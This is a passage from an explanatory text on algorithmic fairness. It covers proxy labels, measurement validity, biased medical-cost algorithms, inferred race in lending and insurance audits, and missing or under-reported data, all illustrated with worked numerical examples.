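Even after the lender has defined "creditworthy", its ledger measures something slightly different because of the billing errors. Most evaluations have a similar problem. Courts want to know who will commit another crime but have records of arrests, and hospitals want to know who is ill but have records of diagnoses and bills. A recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest is called a proxy label. If the proxy is more accurate for one group than for another, a comparison of the groups can be wrong even with complete data on the right population.

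### Constructs and their measurements

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought the social sciences' vocabulary for this problem to computer science. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness or a teacher's effectiveness. A researcher operationalises a construct by choosing observable quantities and a rule that links them to it. Even a simple rule, such as using income to measure social status, rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

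Some of the assumptions concern measurement errors. If we measure someone's height many times with a good ruler, the errors average out. But on dating websites, both sexes exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not remove this error, which would distort any comparison of men's and women's heights.

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer again when nothing has changed. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model based on his pupils' test results, and 96 the next year. A measurement is valid if it captures the construct, which Jacobs and Wallach break down into seven aspects:

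| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Sick people generally do have higher medical costs |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
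| Discriminant | Does it also pick up other constructs? | Medical costs depend on access to care as well as on health |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what we have good reason to believe about the construct? | Low status goes with poor health, but wealthy students with low incomes are mostly healthy |
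| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores teach to the test |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on one aspect of it for a bad reason. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but only because they share the defect of treating arrests as a stand-in for offences. Questions about validity also apply to benchmarks for language models.

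### What a causal graph adds

A measure can be poor without being unfair, since it may be equally poor for everyone. A causal graph helps to separate the two cases by showing whether any open path connects the group $A$ to the recorded outcome $W$ without going through the true outcome $Y$.

Suppose $Y$ is illness and $W$ is medical costs. One path runs from race through illness to costs. This path does not harm the measurement, because a sicker group should have higher costs. Another path runs from race through access to care to costs, because people who cannot easily get to a doctor have lower bills however ill they are. Comparing only people who are equally ill closes the first path but leaves the second open. An unexplained association between race and access is enough to create the second path.

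*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds the decision to the causal graph, because it can affect both the true outcome and the recorded one. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve her health while raising her bills, so if bills are the recorded outcome, she appears to get worse. If doctors enrol one group more often, the decision adds another path from group to recorded outcome. The decision cannot add this path when the outcome is already settled before the prediction, such as how many calories a meal contains.

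### Medical costs as a measure of need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the most widely used. They had its scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and the patients' later bills and medical records. The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

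The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Ideally it would have chosen the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is a difference between two potential outcomes and is hard to predict. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The algorithm's developer used costs to represent needs, and predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

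If we take cost as the outcome, the algorithm comes close to satisfying sufficiency, so an evaluator who had only cost, the developer's label, would have found little wrong. Black patients with a median score had costs of $5,147 in the following year, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then repeated the test with health as the outcome. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

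Black patients cost more overall than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, a difference that comparing average costs would not have revealed. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain this difference. The paper suggests that practical obstacles such as transport, work and childcare may contribute, along with distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

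The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. A condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may look healthier than they are. If this affects Black patients more, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than one condition.

To see how much the label matters, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

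| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

In the table, predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The paper's better-known figure is larger, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced white patients above the original algorithm's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used actual illness counts, which no model has in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

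Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

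### Judging the true outcome from a proxy

Obermeyer and colleagues could test the algorithm on health because they had the medical records. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) examine what an evaluator can conclude about the true outcome by testing sufficiency on a proxy. This depends on whether the proxy causes the true outcome or the reverse.

A proxy is downstream if the true outcome causes it, as illness causes medical costs. They call a downstream proxy graphically unbiased if it is independent of group given the true outcome, $W\perp A\mid Y$. Their graphs also assume that the model's inputs affect the proxy only through the true outcome. Let $r_1$ be the share of true cases that the record lists as cases, and $r_0$ the share of non-cases that it wrongly lists as cases. For people with score $\hat p$ in group $a$,

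$$P(W=1\mid \hat p,A=a)=r_0+(r_1-r_0)\,P(Y=1\mid \hat p,A=a).$$

If the model satisfies sufficiency on the true outcome, the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the left-hand side must be too. A model that fails sufficiency on the proxy therefore also fails it on the true outcome.

Passing a fairness test on the proxy doesn't show that a model would pass on the true outcome unless further assumptions hold. If the record lists the same share of cases and non-cases as cases ($r_1 = r_0$), it carries no information about the true outcome, and every model passes. When the outcome is binary, any difference between $r_1$ and $r_0$ is enough in theory to detect a true gap, but a noisy record shrinks the measured gap. If $r_1$ is 55% and $r_0$ is 45%, a true difference of 20 percentage points shows up as 2.

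Outcomes with more than two levels are even harder to check. If a record shows only who is ill, two groups may have the same illness rate at every score even though one group has most of the severe cases. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact assumptions for future work.

An upstream proxy is a cause of the true outcome, as high blood pressure is of stroke. It is graphically unbiased if the true outcome is independent of group given the proxy, $Y\perp A\mid W$. The implications then run the other way:

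| Proxy | Unbiased if | What follows without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream ($Y\to W$) | $W\perp A\mid Y$ | A model that fails on the proxy fails on the true outcome |
| Upstream ($W\to Y$) | $Y\perp A\mid W$ | A model that passes on the proxy passes on the true outcome |

Neither rule holds when the proxy is biased. A score that passes the test on a biased proxy fails it on the true outcome, unless two effects happen to cancel. Suppose the record includes 90% of cases in group 1 but only 60% in group 2, and never lists a non-case as a case. A score that corresponds to a recorded rate of 36% in both groups passes the test, but the true rates are 40% in group 1 (0.36/0.9) and 60% in group 2 (0.36/0.6).

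Mhasawade and colleagues checked this logic in simulations. They generated 10,000 people from each of four causal graphs, used half of the data to train a separate model for each outcome, and tested sufficiency on the other half. In the graph with three downstream proxies, the model trained on the biased proxy satisfied sufficiency for that proxy but violated it for the true outcome and the two unbiased proxies. The violation appeared smaller for the noisier of the unbiased proxies. The model trained on the true outcome satisfied sufficiency for the unbiased proxies and violated it for the biased one. Because the data were generated from the assumed graphs, the results confirm the reasoning but cannot show how often real proxies are biased.

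They also reanalysed a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, treating costs as a biased proxy for health, and chronic conditions as an unbiased one. When a model predicted costs without using race, white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, but Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at costs might try to close the cost gap by giving the model each patient's race. This made costs roughly equal at each score but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The model had learned that Black patients cost less than white patients with similar records, so it lowered their scores.

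The method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and researchers cannot identify it from the data alone. Mhasawade and colleagues had to assume that chronic conditions were such a proxy, which is doubtful if doctors miss more illness in Black patients.

### When one group's cases go unrecorded

A biased record distorts some metrics but not others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 300 true cases of a disease, and a classifier flags 70% of the cases and 20% of the non-cases in both groups. Doctors record 90% of the cases in group 1 and 60% in group 2. Whether they record a case does not depend on whether the classifier flags it, and they never record the disease in someone who doesn't have it.

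| | Truth (each group) | Record, group 1 | Record, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 300 | 270 | 180 |
| Cases flagged | 210 | 189 | 126 |
| Non-cases | 700 | 730 | 820 |
| Non-cases flagged | 140 | 161 | 224 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The true positive rate is unaffected because the recorded cases are like a random sample of all the cases. The other two metrics are distorted because flagged but unrecorded cases, 21 in group 1 and 84 in group 2, are counted as false alarms. An evaluator would report violations of equalized odds and predictive parity, although the classifier performs identically in the two groups. If the developer responded by flagging fewer people in group 2, the classifier would miss more cases in the group whose illnesses doctors already overlook.

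Incomplete recording can distort the measured true positive rate. Suppose half of the 300 true cases in group 2 see a doctor regularly. Doctors record all 150 of these cases but only 30 of the other 150, which again makes 180. If the classifier flags 90% of the regular visitors and 50% of the others, it catches 210 of the 300 true cases, or 70%. Among the 180 recorded cases, it catches 135 regular visitors and 15 others, so the measured true positive rate is 83%, and group 2 now seems better served than group 1. If the classifier instead flags 50% of the regular visitors and 90% of the others, the measured rate drops to 57%, while the true rate is still 70%.

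A classifier trained on the record is likely to err in the first direction, because it learns to recognise the people whose illnesses doctors record. The evaluator then tests it on the same kind of people and overestimates how well it performs.

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied how biased labels in training data affect models. They took seven datasets, changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, and tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. In separate experiments they removed some or all members of that group from the training data. Changing the labels did more damage than removing people, especially when the other features made it easy to infer a person's group. The comparison depends on the unaltered labels being correct, which is questionable for datasets such as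 COMPAS.

### Correcting for a biased record

Imposing a fairness metric on the recorded outcome doesn't reliably remove disparities in the true outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which constraints that depend on a biased label failed to remove them. Demographic parity, which doesn't use the label, did remove them in the original simulation, but only because the simulated bias was a uniform shift.

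The most direct remedy is to check some of the records. Suppose doctors examine a random quarter of the 820 people in group 2 whom the record lists as healthy. They should find about 30 cases among these 205 people, which implies about 120 missed cases among all 820. In the original example, the classifier will have flagged about 21 of the 30, or 84 of the 120, so the corrected true positive rate is (126 + 84)/300, or 70%. If doctors mostly record regular visitors and the classifier favours them too, it will have flagged only about 15 of the 30, or 60 of the 120. The corrected rate is then (150 + 60)/300, which is also 70%, rather than the measured 83%.

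This works without any assumption about why doctors missed the cases, provided that the sample is random and the examination is accurate. The estimate would be imprecise, though, because it depends on so few newly found cases. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues point out in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) that true outcomes are often unavailable even for a subsample. The lender, for example, has no examination that reveals who is creditworthy.

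An evaluator can also correct a metric using known or assumed error rates, as with the ledger's share of defaulters. If doctors record 60% of group 2's cases regardless of the flag, dividing the measured positive predictive value by 0.6 gives the true one (0.36/0.6 = 0.60). *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses such assumptions in training. The developer specifies the probability that a label is wrong, separately for each group if necessary, and the model learns to predict the unbiased label. When no single value for that probability is defensible, as with arrests used as a proxy for crimes, an evaluator can still compute bounds.

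### Combining several proxies

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, object to Obermeyer and colleagues' suggestion of replacing one proxy with another. A model that treats two groups alike on chronic conditions may still treat them differently on some other aspect of health. They propose collecting several imperfect proxies and treating true health as a latent variable, an unobserved common cause that the analyst infers from how the proxies relate to one another.

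The main assumption is that the proxies are independent of each other given the true outcome. Even under this assumption, two yes-or-no proxies are too few. They have four possible combinations of answers, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of people who are ill and two error rates for each proxy. With three proxies there are seven independent proportions and seven unknowns, which is just enough if every proxy is informative. An analyst can then estimate the error rates separately in each group and see whether they differ.

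Epidemiologists also use the Hui–Walter method, which needs only two tests but applies them in two populations with different rates of the disease. It assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. If the two populations are the groups being compared, the method assumes there is none of the bias the evaluator wants to detect.

Boeschoten and colleagues tried their approach on the synthetic health data, using a linear model with normally distributed errors. They first corrected a cost-based score for race, which reduced the racial gap in chronic conditions only slightly. A score based on latent health reduced it much more. Some improvement was to be expected, because chronic conditions were among the proxies used to measure latent health.

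Correcting for race helped a little here, whereas Mhasawade and colleagues found that adding race widened the gap. The results differ because the two models make predictions differently. Boeschoten and colleagues included race when they estimated their model, but then predicted everyone's score as if all the patients were Black. The model of Mhasawade and colleagues used each patient's actual race and so gave Black patients lower scores.

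The independence assumption is hard to defend for medical records. Bills, diagnoses and prescriptions all require a visit to a doctor, so they are associated even among people who are equally ill. A latent variable based on them will partly measure access to care, and adding more proxies of the same kind won't help. The model can allow race to affect one proxy directly, but only if there are other proxies for comparison that race does not affect directly.

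Proxies from a different source are therefore better. Vishnubhatla and colleagues give the example of disaster losses, which American counties report with varying care. Sensor readings reflect the severity of a flood but do not depend on how carefully the county reports its losses. The researchers' method first uses such readings to estimate the underlying damage. It then infers which reports are biased and compares them with unbiased reports of similar damage.

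The method assumes that the reporting process does not affect the sensors. The basic version also assumes that every biased report is off by the same amount on average. The proof that the bias is identifiable treats the underlying damage and the presence of bias as known, so it leaves out the hardest step, recovering them from the data.

### Labels that people assign

For some tasks, such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic, the recorded outcome is an annotator's judgement. Developers usually take the majority view as the truth and treat disagreement as noise. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat annotation as measurement and split the error into three parts. Some items are hard for everyone, some annotators are consistently stricter or less careful than others, and any annotator can do worse on some occasions than on others. They also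 allow that there may be no single truth, so that two people can apply different but consistent standards of what is offensive.

To separate these, they used 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

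The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items when the researchers took the consensus as the truth. But ambiguous items had lower odds of error (an odds ratio of 0.68) when the researchers counted an answer as an error only if the annotator later rejected it. Annotators stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed. The ninefold figure is partly circular, however, because the researchers had used the same annotations to identify the ambiguous items.

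Chew and colleagues have mixed evidence for their conclusion that individual standards describe this task better than a single shared truth. In the analysis of who accepted whose answers, the variance was 0.94 between items and 1.16 between judges, so the difficulty of the item mattered almost as much as who was judging. The variance due to particular pairs of people agreeing or disagreeing was only 0.23. Four annotators are also too few to show how people in general differ.

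If the annotators hold different standards, a majority vote builds the most common one into the label. A model can then appear accurate for everyone while missing what a minority of readers finds offensive. Measuring disagreement will not catch an error that all the annotators share. If none of them knows a dialect and all read its friendly insults as abuse, they will agree almost perfectly, and the label will be biased against the dialect's speakers. To detect this bias, the evaluator needs annotators who know the dialect.

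## Checking recorded group membership and features

The lender's comparison assumes that each borrower's race is known, but American lenders often have no record of it. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid racial discrimination and generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race, except for mortgages. Health plans often lack the information too, because it is expensive to collect and some members fear discrimination if they reveal it. Auditors therefore infer race from other data, and the inferred race can be wrong, just as a proxy label can be wrong about the outcome.

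### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial makeup of people with a given surname, taken from census tables, and updates it using the person's neighbourhood. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the calculation for a person with surname $s$ in area $g$. It takes a product $w_r$ for each race $r$ and divides it by the sum of the products for all races:

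$$w_r=P(r\mid s)\times P(g\mid r),\qquad P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with the surname who belong to race $r$, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of all people of race $r$ who live in the area. Suppose 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in 10,000 of its white people live in the area. The two products, in ten-thousandths, are $0.4\times3=1.2$ and $0.6\times1=0.6$, so the probability that the person is Black rises from 40% to $1.2/1.8$, or 67%. If the country has five times as many white people as Black people, most of the area's residents are white, but living there still raises the probability because Black people make up a larger share of the area's population than of the country's.

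The formula is correct only if surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names. Colorado's 2023 draft rules would have required life insurers to use BIFSG when testing for racial disparities.

BISG supported a $98 million fine against a major car lender, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). Two later studies found that BISG tends to overstate disparities, and Chen and colleagues set out to explain why.

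### Why errors in group labels can shrink or widen a gap

Suppose a lender approves 80% of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 60% of the 1,000 in group 2, and an auditor mislabels a random 20% of each group as belonging to the other. The applicants labelled group 1 are then 800 actual members, of whom the lender approves 640, and 200 members of group 2, of whom it approves 120, so their approval rate is 76%. The same calculation gives 64% for those labelled group 2. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 12 points when the true gap is 20.

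Now suppose the labels still swap 200 people from each group, but the lender approves the mislabelled people at the other group's rate. It approves 60% of the 200 from group 1 and 80% of the 200 from group 2. Since the overall rates are still 80% and 60%, it must approve 680 of the 800 correctly labelled members of group 1 and 440 of the 800 in group 2.

| Labels | Approved, labelled group 1 | Approved, labelled group 2 | Gap |
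|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 20% swapped at random | 76% (640 + 120) | 64% (480 + 160) | 12 points |
| 20% swapped, approved at the other group's rate | 84% (680 + 160) | 56% (440 + 120) | 28 points |

The labels are right for 80% of people in both of the last two rows, so we can't infer the direction of the error from their accuracy. It depends on why the labels are wrong. Random typing errors shrink the gap, but labels based on addresses can widen it. This is because a member of group 2 who lives in a rich neighbourhood where most people belong to group 1 is likely to get the wrong label and also to have the income needed for approval.

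Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods. In the rich one live 70 members of group 1 and 30 of group 2, and in the poor one 30 and 70. An auditor who knows only the neighbourhoods can assign everyone to the more likely group. Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead, so that each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group 1 and 0.3 of a person in group 2. The first two lending policies in the table are theirs, and the third reverses the second:

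| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap with assigned labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 in the rich neighbourhood, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approves 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 in the rich neighbourhood, 30% and 20% in the poor one | 30 | 54 | 22 |

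Using assigned labels overestimates the gap under all three policies. Weighting estimates it correctly under the first policy, where the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group. Under the third, the lender favours members of group 1 over their neighbours in group 2, and weighting underestimates the gap, even though this is the case an auditor looking for discrimination most wants to catch.

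Mortgage applicants do report their race, so Chen and colleagues could check both methods on about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012. Assigned labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The public data omit names, so the researchers inferred race from the census tract alone, and the results may not hold for full BISG.

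The size of the error also depended on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning a label. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of people with no label from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement tended to grow. The lower cutoff did better only because two opposite errors partly offset each other, which might not happen in other data.

### Why the gap is only bounded

A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem, because no dataset contains both race and decisions. The lender's file contains decisions and addresses, and the census contains race and addresses. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that two such datasets generally do not identify the gap, however large the datasets are, and derives the exact range of gaps that the data allow.

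Suppose the lender approves a share $p$ of applicants in a neighbourhood, and a share $q$ of all applicants there belong to group 1. The share who both belong to group 1 and get approved must lie between $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 of the 100 people belong to group 1 and the third policy above approves 77 people, so between 47 and 70 of the approvals went to group 1. In the poor neighbourhood, 30 people belong to group 1 and the policy approves 23 people, so between 0 and 23 of the approvals went to group 1. In total, the lender approved between 47 and 93 of the 100 members of group 1, and the rest of its 100 approvals went to group 2. Group 1's approval rate minus group 2's could therefore be anything from −6 to 86 percentage points.

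Under the first policy, everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, so the gap must be 40 points. In general, the range of possible gaps is narrow when the proxies predict either the group or the decision well.

To get a single number from weak proxies, an auditor can assume that decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same proxies. Weighting is exact under this assumption, but the assumption rules out any difference in treatment between people from different groups who have the same proxies, which is often what the audit is meant to find. The one good case for the assumption is when a model makes the decisions and the proxies include all its inputs, because it then holds automatically.

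Kallus and colleagues computed the range for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to infer race. All the ranges were wide and included both the true gap and zero. Using both barely narrowed the range compared with using county alone.

Proxies for race worked better for a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because the genes that affect the right dose are also strongly associated with race. The outcome was whether a patient needed a high dose. Using genes as the proxy was enough to establish that the model had a lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for others, even though the data did not link race to individual outcomes. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear. An auditor can therefore learn something from inferred race, but needs much better proxies than county and income.

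### Proxy race in a regression

Regulators often want to know whether a racial gap remains after adjusting for legitimate factors such as age, so auditors include inferred race in a regression. Xin and colleagues tested this approach on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, then used BIFSG to label each voter with their most probable race.

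The labels were right for 81% of voters overall, but the figures differ greatly by group. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the study's confusion matrix, which counts how many voters of each reported race received each label.

| Reported race | Voters | Share of them with the right label | Share of people with this label who report this race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% |
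| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% |

The paper reports only the last column as accuracy, which makes the labels for Black voters look better than they are. Almost a third of Black voters (140,072) were labelled "white".

Xin and colleagues show that each estimated group effect is a weighted average of the true effects for the people who share an inferred label. In their data, this mixing alone pulls every group's estimate towards that of the white majority. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. The researchers isolated the effect of mixing by assigning each voter the average premium for their reported race and comparing these averages across the inferred labels, which reduced the difference to $1.71. With the actual premiums and the inferred labels,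 the difference was $3.42.

The two results correspond to the 12-point and 28-point gaps in the example above. Replacing premiums with group averages removes any link between a voter's premium and the chance of a wrong label. Actual premiums are linked to that chance because both premiums and labelling errors vary by ZIP code. After adjusting for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimates for Black voters still differed by race measure: the difference was $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74 with reported race. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted estimates were nearly the same under both measures.

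These premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so labels based partly on ZIP code were unusually likely to pick up price differences. An audit of what individual drivers pay might find a weaker effect. The study still shows that a regression with inferred race can exaggerate one group's disparity while estimating another's fairly accurately.

A more direct remedy is to ask some people their race. American lenders may invite applicants to state it voluntarily for compliance checks. With even a modest sample of answers, a lender could see how often its labels are wrong and whether it approves mislabelled people at unusual rates, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Alternatively, a trusted third party could hold the data on race and do the comparison without showing the lender anyone's answer.

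### When a recorded zero means "not seen"

Features can also be more complete for one group than another. American counties use administrative records to predict which families need attention from child welfare services. The records include psychiatric treatment paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but often omit treatment covered by private insurance. A privately insured parent who has had treatment may therefore be recorded as having had none. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, call this problem differential feature under-reporting.

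Suppose 20 of every 100 parents have had psychiatric treatment, whether their insurance is public or private, but the county has records of all 20 cases among the publicly insured and only 5 among the privately insured. A model that flags everyone with a record of treatment would flag 20% of publicly insured parents and 5% of privately insured parents.

Under-reporting also affects training. Some people recorded as zero did have treatment, so a linear model gives treatment too little weight and relies more on other features correlated with it. Akpinar and colleagues find that the group with less complete records usually has fewer people flagged. The reverse is possible in theory if features that raise the predicted risk are negatively correlated, but this appears uncommon.

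They examined the effect of under-reporting in one county's birth records, using a model that predicted whether child protective services would remove a baby within three years. When they set the mental and behavioural health features to zero for all families not on Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often than before. The original records were probably already incomplete, so the full effect of under-reporting may be larger. Whether selection harms these families depends on its consequences. A similar model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is used to offer voluntary help, whereas other models lead to investigations.

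The obvious remedies can make things worse. Leaving out the health features reversed the gap between Medicaid and other families, and increased the selection of Black families when the model selected fewer than about 7% of families overall. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the researchers erased some people's prior offences and then replaced every zero with a prediction. Many of the zeros were genuine, so the model selected the affected group too often. Training only on people with at least one recorded offence gave the right weights but increased the disparity, because the model still received false zeros when it made predictions.

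Akpinar and colleagues do better by estimating how many zeros are false. Suppose the records show an average of 0.6 doctor's visits per person, half the people have a zero, and each person's visits have a 75% chance of being on file, however many there were. The true average is $0.6/0.75=0.8$. The missing 0.2 visits per person all belong to the half with zeros, so the best single value to fill in for them is 0.4. Filling in values this way, combined with a similar correction during training, reduced the disparities considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. But the researchers had erased the values at random within a group, as the method requires. If people with many visits are more likely to pay privately, and so to have their visits go unrecorded, 0.4 is too low.

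### When a blank is informative

If nobody orders a medical test, the patient's record usually has a visible blank where the result would be. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three reasons why these blanks may be more common in one group. Members of that group may have less access to care. Guidelines may tell doctors to order a test only for symptoms typical of another group. Or doctors may order the test only when they suspect an abnormal result.

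A missing test result is informative if patients without the test have different outcomes from otherwise similar patients who had it. If doctors skip a test because the patient looks well, the missing result is a sign of good health. Filling it in with the average result, which comes mostly from patients who worried their doctors, would make the patient look sicker than they are. If the result is missing because the laboratory's machine was broken that week, its absence is unrelated to the patient's health, and the results of similar patients can provide a reasonable estimate.

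A missing test result can also mean different things in different groups. Suppose 900 patients in group 1 have no test because their doctors saw no need for one, and 5% of them are ill. Another 100 patients in group 2 have no test because they could not get one, and 20% of them are ill. If a model's only information about these patients is that the test is missing, it will assign all 1,000 a risk of 6.5% (65/1,000), which is less than a third of the true risk for those in group 2.

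In 2022 Jeanselme and colleagues tested several ways of filling in missing values in the records of 36,296 intensive care patients. They used up to 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict death within the following week, and assumed that the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk would get priority for extra care. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor.

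| How the researchers filled in the blanks | AUC |
|---|---|
| Median result for each test | 0.748 |
| Prediction from the patient's other tests | 0.742 |
| Prediction from the other tests and group membership | 0.738 |
| The same, with markers telling the model which values were missing | 0.786 |

The increase in the last row shows that the blanks carried information about survival. The second and third methods were almost equally accurate overall but had opposite effects on Black patients. Adding group membership to the predictions halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in missed deaths, to their disadvantage. But the same method produced the smallest gap in missed deaths between women and men. No method was consistently the fairest in the researchers' simulations either.

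Guidance on missing data often recommends including variables such as group membership, because this makes it more plausible that values are missing at random given the recorded data. The intensive care results show that doing so can widen a gap between groups. Developers should therefore compare the gaps under several methods of handling missing data, and ask clinicians why each test is not ordered for some patients, since the reason cannot be determined from the data alone.

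An evaluator testing a finished system has less freedom in handling missing values. The way the system fills them in is part of the system, so the test records need to have the same kinds of values missing as the records it will process in use. If the evaluator first completes the test records from a later review of patients' charts, the error rates will not apply to the system as hospitals use it.

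## Working out what missing people and outcomes hide

The lender has no repayment outcomes for the applicants its officers refused, and many lenders also discard the refused applications. Whether the remaining records can support a claim about all applicants depends on why the other data are missing. An evaluator can draw those reasons as a causal graph and use it to work out which quantities the records still determine.

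### Missingness graphs

The graph for the earlier school survey, in which some pupils did not report their weight, is a missingness graph. The arrows into a variable's switch represent the reasons its values are missing, and the recorded copy shows the true value only when the switch is on.

Suppose all 100 younger pupils answer and 20 of them are obese, but only 50 of the 100 older pupils answer, of whom 20 are obese. Among the pupils who answered, 40 of 150 are obese, or 27%. If only age influences whether a pupil answers, the older pupils who stayed silent are like those who answered, so the rate among all older pupils is 40%. The rate for the whole school is then the average of 20% and 40%, which is 30%. With $O$ for obesity, $O^*$ for its recorded copy, $G$ for age group and $S=1$ for a switch that is on,

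$$P(O)=\sum_g P(O^*\mid G=g,S=1)\,P(G=g).$$

The last factor comes from all the pupils, including the silent ones, so the school should not delete their rows.

Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, and Mohan and Pearl show how to tell them apart on a causal graph. Data are missing completely at random if no variable in the study influences which values are missing, as when pupils lose their questionnaires by accident. They are missing at random if only variables recorded for everyone, such as age, influence which values are missing. All other data are missing not at random. Most software assumes one of the first two classes, but data that are missing not at random can still be used to answer some questions.

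Suppose that people with high incomes tend to leave the income field on a loan form blank. The lender can't tell from the completed forms how many applicants have high incomes, but it can tell how often high-income borrowers default, provided that those who fill in the field default as often as those who leave it blank. In general, complete rows give the right $P(Y\mid X)$ if $Y$ is independent of which values are missing, given $X$.

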